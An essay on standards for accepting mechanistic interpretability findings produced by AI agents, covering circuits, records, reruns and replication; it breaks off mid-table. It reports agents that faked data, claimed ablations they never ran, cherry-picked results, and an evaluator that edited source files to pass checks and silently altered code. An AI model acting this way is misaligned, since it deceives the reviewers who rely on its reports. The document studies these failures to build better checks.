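# Standards for accepting mechanistic interpretability findings produced by AI

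## What interpretability agents claim and what accepting a claim means

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Until recently, people did nearly all of this work by hand. A researcher would pick a part of a model, guess what it did, run an experiment and revise the guess. Language models now do a growing share of this work. An interpretability agent is a language model with tools that designs and runs such experiments and writes up the result. It produces a finding, which is a claim about what some part of a model does, with the evidence for it. Other people may want to rely on that finding to edit the model, monitor it or decide whether to release it. An acceptance standard is the set of tests a finding must pass before they rely on it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field,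 describes the field's standards as still evolving, and this applies to findings by both people and agents.

### The parts of a model

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, the residual stream. Each layer adds to that vector twice. First come the attention heads, which move information between positions: a head gives each earlier token a weight and copies something over from the tokens with high weights. Then the MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron) transforms each position's vector separately, often retrieving factual knowledge as it does so. Heads and MLP layers are the components of the model. Leaving out some rescaling, the residual stream after layer $L$ is

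$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ encodes the input tokens. This sum is a large part of why anyone can hope to study one component at a time. Each contributes a separate term, which an experimenter can remove or replace, although later components will react to the change.

Activations are the numbers that the model computes on a particular input. A neuron is one of these numbers inside an MLP layer. Early researchers hoped to find one concept per neuron, but many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers moved to features, which are directions in the model's activations that they take to stand for a concept. They usually find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that they train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A circuit is a set of connected components that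 together carry out a task.

Observing activations reveals only correlations, so experimenters also intervene. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to its mean or to a value from another input. In activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on two inputs and replaces a component's activation in one run with its activation from the other. If the output shifts, the component was carrying something that differs between the inputs. Steering adds a feature's direction to the activations as the model generates text, to see how the output changes.

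### A circuit that completes a sentence

The standard example of a circuit comes from indirect object identification (IOI). In this task, the model is given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, does this. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit (the raw score for a candidate next token) than the wrong name 99.3% of the time. The right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average.

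A simple procedure for the task is to find the names, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues looked for heads that carry out these steps, starting at the output and working backwards. They patched in activations from sentences in which three unrelated names had replaced the original ones, changing a head's effect only along chosen routes. A few late heads, called "Name Movers", mattered most. They attend to the name Mary and copy it to the output. To check the copying, the team fed names straight through the heads' weights, and the same name came out among the top five tokens over 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. Earlier in the model, "S-Inhibition" heads turn the Name Movers' attention away from John, and "Duplicate Token" heads detect that John has occurred twice. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

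Some of those heads don't fit the procedure. Backup Name Movers normally do little and take over the copying only when the regular ones are ablated. Negative Name Movers push against the right answer, perhaps as a hedge. The study also did not analyze the MLP layers, even though ablating all of them after the first layer leaves the model unable to do the task. The finding is probably the best known of its kind, but it is partial. Wang and colleagues reported these gaps themselves, along with the circuit's failure on the hardest of their own tests.

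### Four sizes of claim

Suppose an agent finds that the twenty passages that most strongly activate an SAE feature are all in Portuguese, and reports that the feature represents Portuguese. The agent may be right, but the same passages would also fit a feature for Romance languages, the letter "ã", or Brazilian football reports.

A feature's label can describe the topic of the examples that activate it most and miss what mainly drives the feature. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a feature that a language model, working in a single pass from the most activating examples, had labelled as expressions of knowledge and understanding about technology and troubleshooting. The feature responded mainly to informal French, and the examples happened to be about computers.

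The smallest claim is a feature label, such as "this feature represents Portuguese", which states when a feature is active. A claim about a component's role states what the component does for some task, as in "this head copies the name to the output". A circuit claim states that a set of components together produce a behaviour. The largest claims are about the whole model, such as "it has no hidden goal". Evidence for a smaller claim is not enough to establish a larger one, but it is tempting to use it that way because people who make safety decisions mostly want claims about the whole model, while agents mostly produce smaller ones.

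A label can accurately describe when a feature activates even if the feature has no effect on the model's behavior. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues distinguished two readings of a label. On the observational reading, the neuron is active on all and only the texts that refer to the concept, and on the causal reading, the neuron is part of how the model handles that concept. They tested labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the IOI model. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind the labels implied. A feature that detects Portuguese perfectly might therefore play no part in the model's ability to write Portuguese, and only an intervention such as steering or ablation would show whether it does.

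Describing the role of each head doesn't fully describe a circuit either. Someone could describe every Name Mover correctly and still miss the backups, which stay inactive until an ablation. Roles can also be less stable than their names suggest. One published analysis of IOI in another small model, Pythia-160M, had described head 2.6 as a "previous-token head", one that attends to the token just before. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, checked this on 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases. The description may fit the sentences the original researchers studied, but it is doubtful as a general account of the head, and that makes a circuit built from such descriptions doubtful too.

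The largest difference in scope is between claims about a circuit and claims about the whole model. The IOI circuit explains behaviour on one sentence pattern, while the claim that a model has no hidden goal covers every component on every input. Explaining particular behaviours, however many, cannot rule out a mechanism elsewhere in the model. Barez and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a team examines 30% of a model's computations, finds no circuit for deception and declares the model safe, but the circuit is in the other 70%. They recommend that the team report how much it searched and with what tools, and claim only that "no deception circuit was found within" a stated set of components. The evidence can support this narrower claim, but the broader one also requires other evidence, such as behavioural testing.

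### From neuron labels to agents

Automation began with the smallest claims, those about single neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Steven Bills and others at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 and then score its own explanations. GPT-4 followed the same steps for every neuron and did not choose which experiments to run. Just over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one percent, got an explanation that scored 0.8 or more on a scale where 1 is best, and the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI acknowledged that the explanations described correlations and left out a neuron's downstream effects. For example, a neuron that is active on full stops might help the model predict a capital letter or count sentences, and the method couldn't tell which. OpenAI's stated ambition was for models to "form, test, and iterate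 on fully general hypotheses" as a researcher would.

Such pipelines are still used on SAE features. The LessWrong post *Automating Interpretability with Agents* reports a manual check of 50 features from Gemma-2, an open Google model, in which 38% of the automatic explanations failed. Some were too broad or too narrow, some were plainly wrong, and some described the input when the feature was about what the model would output next.

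Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) took a step towards OpenAI's ambition with MAIA, an agent for studying image models, which they described in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*. MAIA combined GPT-4V, a model that handles text and images, with a programming interface for experiments. It could fetch the 15 images on which a neuron was most active, generate new images and edit existing ones. If a neuron seemed to respond to bow ties, MAIA could remove the bow tie from an image and measure the neuron's activity again. People still had to catch confirmation bias and conclusions drawn from small samples. Rott Shaham and colleagues also warned that MAIA's failure to find something is not evidence that it is absent.

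Agents for language models now follow much the same loop. Haklay and colleagues' agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, examines its latest results, states three to five hypotheses that could explain them, chooses the next experiments with a reason for each, and repeats until it is ready to report. It averaged four or five rounds and about 14 tool calls per component. For the Portuguese feature, the agent might observe that the top passages are all Portuguese and list the rival explanations (Romance languages, the letter "ã", football). It would then write test sentences to distinguish between them, such as a Spanish match report and a Portuguese recipe without accents, and measure the feature on each. If the results support the label, it might steer with the feature to see whether the model's English drifts into Portuguese, and then write the report.

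Newer agents also choose what to study. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system takes a request such as "find features related to Spanish", searches for features that separate Spanish prompts from others, and passes the best candidates to a second agent. The second agent tries to refute each explanation with 12 examples that should activate the feature and 12 matched examples that should not. Goodfire, an interpretability company, gave its agent more freedom. It supplied a genomics model, an SAE and the genome of *E. coli*, and told the agent little more than to find interesting features. According to Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent*, the agent found a feature for ribosomal RNA that human researchers had already found and published.

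The evidence that this freedom improves the findings is mixed. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando found that, on their own metrics, refined explanations beat the single-pass label for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the language model behind the agent. The agent in the LessWrong post only matched the scores of a fixed pipeline, and Haklay and colleagues' agent did about as well as a single pass when they compared both with published human analyses. The loop does reliably give the agent more decisions to make about which features to look at, which tests to run and when to stop, and each of these can bias the result.

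### Two ways to be wrong

A reviewer can make two mistakes when judging a finding. The first is a false acceptance, which means accepting a wrong finding. For example, a team might believe the Portuguese label, build a language filter on the feature, and later find out that the feature responds to accents. The second is a false rejection, which means rejecting a true finding. This wastes the work and, if the finding was a warning, may leave a real problem in place. Stricter tests usually reduce false acceptances but increase false rejections.

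The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong findings that a test accepts. How far a reader should trust an accepted finding also depends on how often the agent is wrong. Suppose an agent submits 1,000 findings to a test that accepts 10% of wrong findings and 80% of true ones. If 300 of the findings are wrong, the test accepts 30 wrong findings and 560 true ones, so about 5% of the accepted findings are wrong. If 800 are wrong, the same test accepts 80 wrong findings and 160 true ones, so a third of the accepted findings are wrong.

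Accepting a finding means judging it good enough for a stated use on the present evidence. It does not settle the question permanently, since even careful work by people can need revision. Barez and colleagues give the example of small networks that had learned the operations of mathematical groups. Chughtai and colleagues explained the learned algorithm in 2023, Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete and offered another, and Wu and colleagues showed in 2025 that both were incomplete.

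That judgement is harder to make about an agent's report than about a human paper, partly because agents produce so many reports. Goodfire found that human checking had become the bottleneck, and it calls the backlog of unreviewed results validation debt. It considers this debt "shallow" because an unread result doesn't stop anyone from doing related work, but that holds only as long as nobody builds on the unread results.

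A clear, confident methods section by a human author is weak evidence of careful work, since it takes effort to write and has the author's name on it. An agent writes equally good prose whatever happened in the experiment. Chenhao Tan's talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* describes agents that claimed to have done ablation studies when their code showed otherwise. Goodfire saw one agent make up data showing the expected trend after it failed to download a dataset, and others mistake a bug that gave 100% accuracy for a breakthrough. Those agents ran on 2025 models such as Claude Sonnet 4. Goodfire expected many of these behaviors to fade as models improve, but a reviewer can't tell from the prose whether they have.

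Failed attempts are the hardest part of an agent's work for a reviewer to see. Goodfire's agents sometimes highlighted the one input in a hundred that showed a positive result. People do this too, but an agent can try far more variants in an afternoon and may leave no record of the ones it dropped. If twenty worthless hypotheses each have a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, at least one will pass 64% of the time, and its write-up will look like any other success. How much a reviewer can recover depends on what the agent's builders set it up to save. MAIA chose which results to log, whereas Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system stores every prompt, score and intervention, including those for rejected explanations.

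## Records that let others rerun the work

A reviewer who has only an agent's report can check that the argument is consistent, but not that the experiments happened as described. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied two open-source agents that carry out machine-learning projects and write them up as papers. The task was to classify strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, invented for the study so that the agents were unlikely to have seen it in training. Both agents sometimes used only part of the data, or generated their own, and didn't mention this in the paper. One reported 71% accuracy on data with so many flipped labels that the best possible score was about 70%, and its code showed that it had used only a subset of the data.

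Luo and colleagues then had a language model look for flaws of this kind. Given only the paper, it was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time, so most of the useful evidence was clearly outside the paper.

### What the record should contain

For an interpretability finding, a usable record has seven parts, and each can expose a failure that the others may hide.

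| Part | What it holds | Failure it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The hypothesis, method and expected result, dated before the first run, with later changes | The agent swapped its method for one that gave a better result |
| Human prompts | Everything people told the agent, including hints | The agent answered a different question, or a person supplied the idea it seems to have discovered |
| Code | All scripts, including those that compute the scores, and instructions for running them | The code computes something other than what the report describes |
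| Data | The exact inputs and the rule for choosing them | The agent dropped inconvenient inputs or made up new ones |
| Model version and seeds | The exact model and SAE, the software versions, and the numbers that fix any random choices | The result depends on a different model or a lucky draw |
| Full log | Every run in order, including failures and abandoned attempts | The reported result is the best of many |
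| Report | Each claim, with a pointer to the output that supports it | A claim has no result behind it, or the result contradicts it |

Much of this follows a format that Bai, Holtzman and Tan (2025) proposed in the blog post *MechEvalAgent*. They point out that people usually publish only the steps that led to the answer. Agents record their detours anyway, and these show whether an agent changed its conclusion when the evidence went against it. *XScientist* (2026), a protocol for storing the history of long agent projects, keeps failed and discarded branches because someone who sees only the final success can't tell whether the agent changed its metric midway or dropped a baseline that failed.

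A log of this kind is only useful if the agent, unlike MAIA, can't choose what goes into it. Scribe, a tool from Goodfire, runs the agent's experiments in a notebook that automatically saves the code and its output.

The pointers from claims to outputs also need care. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes a file format in which each claim has its own entry, listing its status, what would disprove it, and where the evidence is. An entry for the Portuguese feature might state that the feature stays inactive on Spanish text, give the activation level that would disprove this, and point to a file of measurements. A reader still has to open the file and compare the numbers, so *From Prose to Properties* (2026) adds a test that a program can run. In this example, the test would reject the claim if the Spanish measurements went over the limit.

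Few research systems publish this much. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) reviewed the public materials of 24 systems, most of them for AI research. They found code for 83% and prompts for 71%, but random seeds or execution traces for only 38%. They define a trace as the seed plus the prompts, tool calls, model and outputs needed to reconstruct a run, so a screenshot or a hand-picked transcript doesn't count. They didn't try to run the code, so the share of systems whose results an outsider could reproduce may be lower.

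### Success with no run behind it

Agents sometimes report success without leaving a record to inspect. Chen (2025), in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, gave eight small machine-learning tasks to agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One setup prompted the agents to reflect on and criticize their work but included no check of the results. The agents claimed success on all eight tasks, but none of the claims had verifiable evidence.

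EviBound adds two automatic checks. Before a run, the agents must write a contract that lists the run's identifier, the files it will produce and the acceptable range for each metric. The system rejects contracts that contain placeholders such as "TBD". After the run, it queries MLflow, a program for logging experiments, to check that the run exists and finished, that the files are there and, if the contract requires it, that the metrics are in range. With both checks in place, seven of eight tasks passed, and the system blocked the other because its contract contained placeholders.

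Logging was optional in the setup without checks, so the result of zero out of eight may partly reflect work that was done but not recorded. The study is also small, with one author and one run per task, and its tables are inconsistent about whether five or six tasks passed when only the check after the run was active. Chen credits the contract check with eliminating two false claims, but the paper's case descriptions show that the later check had already blocked both. The contract check mainly made it unnecessary to run them.

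I think we can safely conclude less than Chen does. An agent's statement that it has finished a task is not evidence that it has, and telling the agent to criticize itself does not reliably produce that evidence. The checks are also a weak test of quality, because a file with a terrible score passes as easily as one with a good score unless someone has set a range for the metric.

### Rerunning thirty interpretability projects

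Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, tested records of this kind in interpretability research. They built MechEvalAgent, an evaluator that runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and both reads and reruns research. They applied it to 30 research outputs in three groups of ten. In the replication group, an agent repeated published work, such as the IOI circuit, and was given the hypothesis in its prompt. In the open-ended group, an agent explored questions without a known answer, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The remaining ten were repositories that human researchers had released with their papers.

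MechEvalAgent works through checklists of yes-or-no items under three headings:

- **Coherence:** Do the conclusions match the recorded results? Did the agent carry out its plan and follow its instructions? Are the effects large enough to matter, the choices justified and the uncertainties reported?
- **Reproducibility:** Does each block of code run, compute the right thing and serve a purpose? A new session of the same model then redoes the experiment from the plan and code. It can't see the report, because it might copy the conclusions. A separate agent compares the two sets of results, which must agree to within 5%.
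- **Generalizability:** Does the finding hold on another model or on new data, and does any new method work on a similar task? The evaluator gets up to three tries to find a suitable model or dataset, and one successful example is enough.

Bai and colleagues ran the evaluation three times and passed an item only if all three runs passed it. This rule reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. Suppose a single run wrongly passes a bad item 30% of the time and wrongly fails a good item 5% of the time. If the runs err independently, requiring three passes lowers the false acceptance rate to about 3% and raises the false rejection rate to about 14%. Runs of the same model probably share some errors, so the reduction in false acceptances would be smaller.

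Over 90% of the outputs failed at least one reproducibility item, and 80% failed at least one coherence item. These figures make the outputs look worse than they are, because a single failure is enough to count and one item only checks whether a block of code repeats another. Counted item by item, the pass rates were 75.0% for replications, 75.7% for open-ended projects and 78.9% for human repositories, so the human work was only slightly better. The difference was clear in the reporting of uncertainty, where 60% of the human repositories passed the item on error bars or significance tests and none of the twenty agent projects did.

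Three authors also completed the checklists by hand, which took hours per output. They found 87 issues. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of these and raised 51 that the human reviewers had missed. Its verdicts agreed with the reviewers' more than 80% of the time. Agreement fell to about 45% on average when the evaluator saw only the report, or could read the code but not run it. Both restricted versions marked too many items as failed. Part of the drop came from the comparison's design, because an evaluator with only the report still had to judge whether the code ran.

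### What the evaluator found

In the IOI replication, the agent wrote that its circuit "strongly supports" the hypothesis, but its notebook gave the circuit's performance as -4.2%. This score is the circuit's preference for the right name divided by the full model's, so 100% would mean that the circuit did as well as the model. At -4.2%, the circuit slightly favoured the wrong name. The agent had carried out all five steps of its plan, so a reviewer who compared only the plan and the code would have found nothing wrong. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent may have drawn on its memory of the published result.

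In another replication, the agent studied how a model completes acronyms, such as "CEO" after "Chief Executive Officer". It reported a correlation of 0.66 to measure how well its circuit worked. MechEvalAgent got 0.72, and the difference appeared in all three runs. MechEvalAgent had followed the stated instructions and used the whole dataset, but one line of the agent's code had limited the calculation to the first 20 examples. The report didn't mention this limit. It was probably not cherry-picking, because the corrected result was better for the agent's claim. Still, the reported number came from a different experiment than the one in the report, and the human reviewer had found no problem.

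In an open-ended project, an agent looked for the circuit that a model uses to handle unanswerable questions. The agent claimed that its circuit was important, but ablating it had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components. Ablating an important circuit should have a larger effect than ablating random components. The human reviewer had noted that the justification was insufficient but did not identify the number that contradicted the claim.

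The code sometimes explained a choice that human reviewers had criticized. In a project on uncertainty, they faulted the agent for switching to GPT-2 Medium without a reason, but the code showed that it switched only after another model failed to load. Human reviewers also caught errors that MechEvalAgent missed. In a project on multilingual instructions, one reviewer noticed that the agent had reported a neuron's support value of +0.13 as if it covered the whole task, when it came from translation alone.

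The human repositories also had gaps. One, for a method of erasing concepts from a model, lacked the code for two of the paper's analyses. Another, on how models track characters' beliefs, included a notebook that wouldn't open because of a missing bracket.

### How far to trust the evaluator

The comparison with human reviewers is weaker evidence than it appears from the headline numbers. Only one person reviewed each output, so we can't tell how often two reviewers would have agreed. All three reviewers co-wrote the paper, and they also rated the quality of MechEvalAgent's explanations above 4.7 out of 5. Nobody planted known errors in the outputs, so the study gives no false acceptance rate. The count of 51 extra issues is also uncertain, since averages in the paper's appendix would imply about 137.

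More worryingly, the evaluator sometimes interfered with the evidence. In early runs, it occasionally edited source files to justify a pass, although its prompt forbade this. It also played down negative evidence when the instructions were ambiguous. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to files and used version control to detect changes, and stricter prompts nearly eliminated the behaviour. But when told to copy and rerun code exactly, it sometimes ran only certain functions or silently altered the copy. An evaluator therefore needs a read-only version of the original record, and someone should compare the code it ran with the code it received.

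### Rerunning and confirming

A successful rerun shows that the recorded computation produces the recorded numbers, but the agent may still have misread them. Anyone who reran the IOI notebook would presumably get -4.2% again, and the rerun would succeed even though the conclusion was wrong. A rerun can also miss bugs. Bai and colleagues describe validation code that can run without error every time, even though it checked only whether an item was in a list when it should have checked whether the item was valid for the task.

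Redoing the experiment from the plan is a somewhat harder test, because it can reveal missing steps and hidden dependencies. But the new session uses the same model and plan, so it may well misinterpret the result in the same way. MechEvalAgent's generalizability items come closer to testing the interpretation, but they are easy to pass. For some models, the evaluator checked only that the early layers had a similar function, which human reviewers considered insufficient. Every generalizability failure occurred in a human repository. Neither the -4.2% circuit nor the circuit that mattered less than random components failed any of these items.

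A failed rerun doesn't show that a finding is false. The notebook with the missing bracket leaves part of the work on beliefs unchecked, but someone could fix it in a minute and get the published result.

Suppose the agent studying the Portuguese feature had tested it only on Portuguese sentences full of accents and English sentences without any. Reruns with the same model, data and seeds would show the same clean separation between the languages, whether the feature responds to Portuguese or to accents. Confirming the label would require testing the feature on text with one but not the other, such as a Portuguese recipe without accents, which the original record doesn't contain.

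## Independent replication and agreement with published results

Testing the Portuguese feature on a recipe without accents means collecting new evidence, which people usually call replication, but the word has no settled meaning. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines "reproducibility" as recomputing a result from the same data and code, and "replicability" as getting consistent results from newly collected data. The Association for Computing Machinery had adopted the opposite usage in 2016. In work on interpretability agents, people use "replication" for at least three procedures.

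| Procedure | What it controls for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat run: the same agent does the task again | Luck in a single run | Mistakes that the agent makes every time |
| Fresh investigation: a different agent or person studies the same question | The first investigator's habits and bugs | Mistakes that both investigators make |
| Published comparison: someone checks the agent's answer against a human analysis | Mistakes that the human researchers avoided | Errors in the published analysis, and answers that the agent remembered |

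### Repeat runs

Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent may design different experiments each time it runs. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) gave agents the same simulated financial data three times and compared their conclusions. When the data contained no effect, three recent models gave the same answer in all three runs for 70% to 85% of datasets. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, did so for 45%, and for only 15% when the data contained a weak effect. Three coin flips would all match 25% of the time. These figures are rough because each condition had only 20 datasets, but a single run of Qwen3-32B is clearly very weak evidence here.

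Runs that agree can still all be wrong. The National Academies illustrate this with arrows that land close together but far from the bull's-eye.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much a circuit finding depends on settings that a replication normally leaves unchanged. The study searched for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small under 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published code, such as the ablation method and the way circuits are scored. It then summarised each circuit in a short statement of which layers mattered most and how large the circuit was. Two combinations gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement (41%) attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the second most common (28%) attributed it to late layers. The random seed, which determined the test sentences, explained almost none of this variation.

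The 73% somewhat overstates the problem because part of the disagreement is about circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, and looked only at which layers mattered, the results differed 27% of the time. The study is also a single-author preprint on one task in one model, and over half of the combinations produced no circuit that met its threshold. Still, an agent could rerun its IOI experiment with a hundred seeds without finding out that another reasonable scoring method would have changed its conclusion.

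The connections found in a circuit also depend on the choice of sentences. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeatedly resampled their data and searched for a circuit each time. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.56. The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

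Changing the search method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small Meta model, reduced the overlap to as little as 0.07. But some of those circuits were poor. The IOI circuits in that comparison had 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of inputs. I expect better circuits to be more stable, although the study doesn't establish that.

An agent that searches thousands of features will usually report the ones with the best explanation scores. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found that for three of four scoring methods, the top ten features from two random samples of text overlapped only about as much as chance would predict. The wording of the explanations stayed similar even when their scores changed a lot. Two runs can therefore produce the same label, such as "Portuguese", even though the evidence for it is much weaker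 in one of them.

### A different investigator

A fresh investigation changes more of these choices at once. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) used four language models to run about 5,000 analyses, testing one hypothesis on each of three datasets. Agents testing the same hypothesis often reached opposite conclusions. Agents whose prompts encouraged them to hunt for a supportive result found support 34 to 66 percentage points more often than agents told that the hypothesis was implausible. A gap remained among the runs that passed an automatic audit.

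People disagree in this way too. One of the datasets came from an earlier study in which 29 human teams tested whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of this and nine did not. Mahale cites a case from interpretability in which two papers reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour and a third found both partly correct.

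A disagreement gives a reviewer something specific to look for, even though it doesn't show which investigator is wrong. A new investigation can also test an explanation in a way its discoverers did not. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) tried to turn Stander and colleagues' explanation of those networks into a mathematical bound, but couldn't get a useful one, partly because the real networks didn't closely match the assumptions the explanation needed.

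### Comparing an agent with six published analyses

Checking an agent against a published answer takes less work, and Haklay and colleagues examined this approach in detail using six circuit analyses. Two covered indirect object identification, in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. The others covered how models pick a later year, complete an acronym, recall an object's colour and track which object is in which box.

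Their agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, studied one component at a time. It could view a head's attention, patch activations, and use the logit lens, which shows the tokens that a component's output favours. Its instructions required patching experiments and tests on new sentences. The system then grouped the components by role. GPT-5 was the judge, and three metrics measured how well the system's component descriptions and groupings agreed with the published analyses.

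The agent seemed competitive with the human experts, but so did a one-shot baseline. In the baseline, the same model explained each component from an initial set of results and could not run more experiments. Either the extra experiments added little, or the comparison couldn't measure what they added.

Haklay and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. The agent tested its hypotheses on new kinds of sentence and revised them, which the baseline could not do. But the metrics scored only the final answer, so an agent that guesses the published role gets the same score as one that establishes it by experiment.

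In its report on head 9.9, one of the IOI Name Movers, the agent correctly concluded that the head attends to the recipient's name and promotes it as the next word. It added that the head works only for human names, not companies, which might be a real discovery. It also claimed that the head carries positional information rather than the name's identity, which is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' finding that the head's weights copy names. A judge that scores the report only on whether it matches "copies the recipient's name" has no good way to credit the first addition or penalize the second.

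### When the published answer is wrong or partial

The comparison also assumes that the human analysis is right. The label "previous-token head" in Pythia-160M is doubtful, because the head often attended more to other tokens. Some labels in the box-tracking circuit are doubtful too. Its original researchers described 40 heads as "value fetchers", which attend to the object in the requested box and copy it to the output. Haklay and colleagues checked these heads on 500 examples, and only 12 attended most to the correct object more than half the time. One did so in 2% of cases. The test is strict, because a head can attend strongly to the right object and even more strongly to something else. But several heads also favoured a wrong object in their output more often than not, and an agent that reported this would have lost marks.

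Even the IOI circuit leaves out important parts of the model's behaviour. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found that it reproduced only 14.2% of the model's errors. Restoring omitted heads raised this to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) examined sentence variants that the model can handle but on which the published procedure predicts failure. If the published circuit were used as the answer key, an agent that correctly identified the missing heads would be marked wrong.

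One remedy is to accept disagreement with the published result if the agent can justify it. The evaluation of *Mechanist* (2026), a newer interpretability agent, used 16 recent papers. The criterion was whether the agent's interpretation matched the original or, if the results differed, whether the agent explained the difference plausibly. A human panel and two judge models rated Mechanist above Claude Code running on Opus 4.8. This criterion is fairer to an agent that corrects a paper, but a plausible explanation can still be false, so someone has to check it against the experiments.

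### Memory and informed guessing

An agent may also know the published answer before it starts. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 what it knew about the IOI circuit, without letting it run experiments or search the web. Claude listed all three main Name Movers and all four S-Inhibition heads by layer and number. GPT-5, the judge, named two of the Name Movers but listed head 7.6 as an S-Inhibition head, which the published analysis does not.

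This was not obvious from the agent's ordinary work. Claude never mentioned recognizing the task, most of its explanations did not use the original terms, and its answers contained mistakes. One clue was the one-shot baseline's description of head 9.9 as implementing a "name mover" pattern.

For box tracking, by contrast, Claude repeatedly denied knowing the published circuit but sketched a broadly similar mechanism, in which early heads link objects to boxes and late heads retrieve the right object. This could be a reasonable guess, because there are only so many sensible ways to do the task. If a model can guess the mechanism without having seen the paper, a correct description is little evidence that the agent's experiments support it.

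An AI agent can reproduce a published result without discovering it, and this problem isn't specific to interpretability. In pilot runs, some of Bertran and colleagues' agents repeated published findings from memory instead of analysing the data. Researchers also sometimes give the agent the answer as a hypothesis, as Bai and colleagues did in their replication tasks. That was reasonable for testing whether the agent could carry out the experiments, but a result that agrees with the hypothesis is then weak evidence that the agent discovered anything. Testbeds with unpublished, built-in mechanisms avoid both problems.

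### Scrambling the evidence

To find out whether the IOI results came from memory or from experiments, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the experimental results before the systems saw them. They shuffled the numbers in each result and mixed the shuffled version with the original:

$$\text{noisy result} = (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled}$$

The system receives the true result at $\alpha = 0$ and only the shuffled one at $\alpha = 1$. A system that ignores its experiments and repeats the published answer should do equally well at every level. Haklay and colleagues tested seven levels, with three random seeds each. The performance of both the agent and the one-shot baseline barely changed up to $\alpha = 0.7$ and then fell substantially.

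The fall shows that neither system was just reciting a memorized answer. The flat part is harder to interpret, because much of the original signal survives at 0.7. Suppose a head gives the name Ryan 0.87 of its attention. After mixing, Ryan keeps at least 0.26, while about 0.61 goes to a random token. In one sentence, the random token looks more important. But if each sentence is shuffled separately, the false peak moves from sentence to sentence while the recipient's name always keeps its share, so the pattern could still be found by a careful reader of many sentences, or by a model that remembered the answer and needed only a hint.

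The sharp fall is also hard to interpret because the agent's prompt told it to base its conclusions only on experimental results. A model that knew the answer might follow this instruction when the results were nonsense, but still rely on memory when they looked roughly right. The test therefore shows that bad evidence can override whatever the model remembers, but it doesn't show how much the model relies on memory under normal conditions.

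### Swapping heads that should be interchangeable

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a check that needs no published answer. If two heads have the same role, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. They made two separate swaps for each pair of heads. One exchanged the query and key weights (KQ), which determine where a head attends, and the other exchanged the value and output weights (OV), which determine what it writes. The distance between the heads is

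$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1,h_2)}+\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}(h_1,h_2)}\right)$$

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far the swap shifts the model's probabilities for the next token. It is zero if the swap changes nothing.

They then used these distances to score the agent's groups. For each head, let $a$ be its average distance to the other heads in its group and $b$ its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. Its silhouette score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. The score is close to 1 if the head is much more interchangeable with its own group than with any other, and negative if it fits another group better. The table gives the average score over all heads. The last column gives the rank correlation between this score and agreement with the published groups.

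| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent (mean) | One-shot (mean) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | -0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | -0.08 | 0.74 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | -0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
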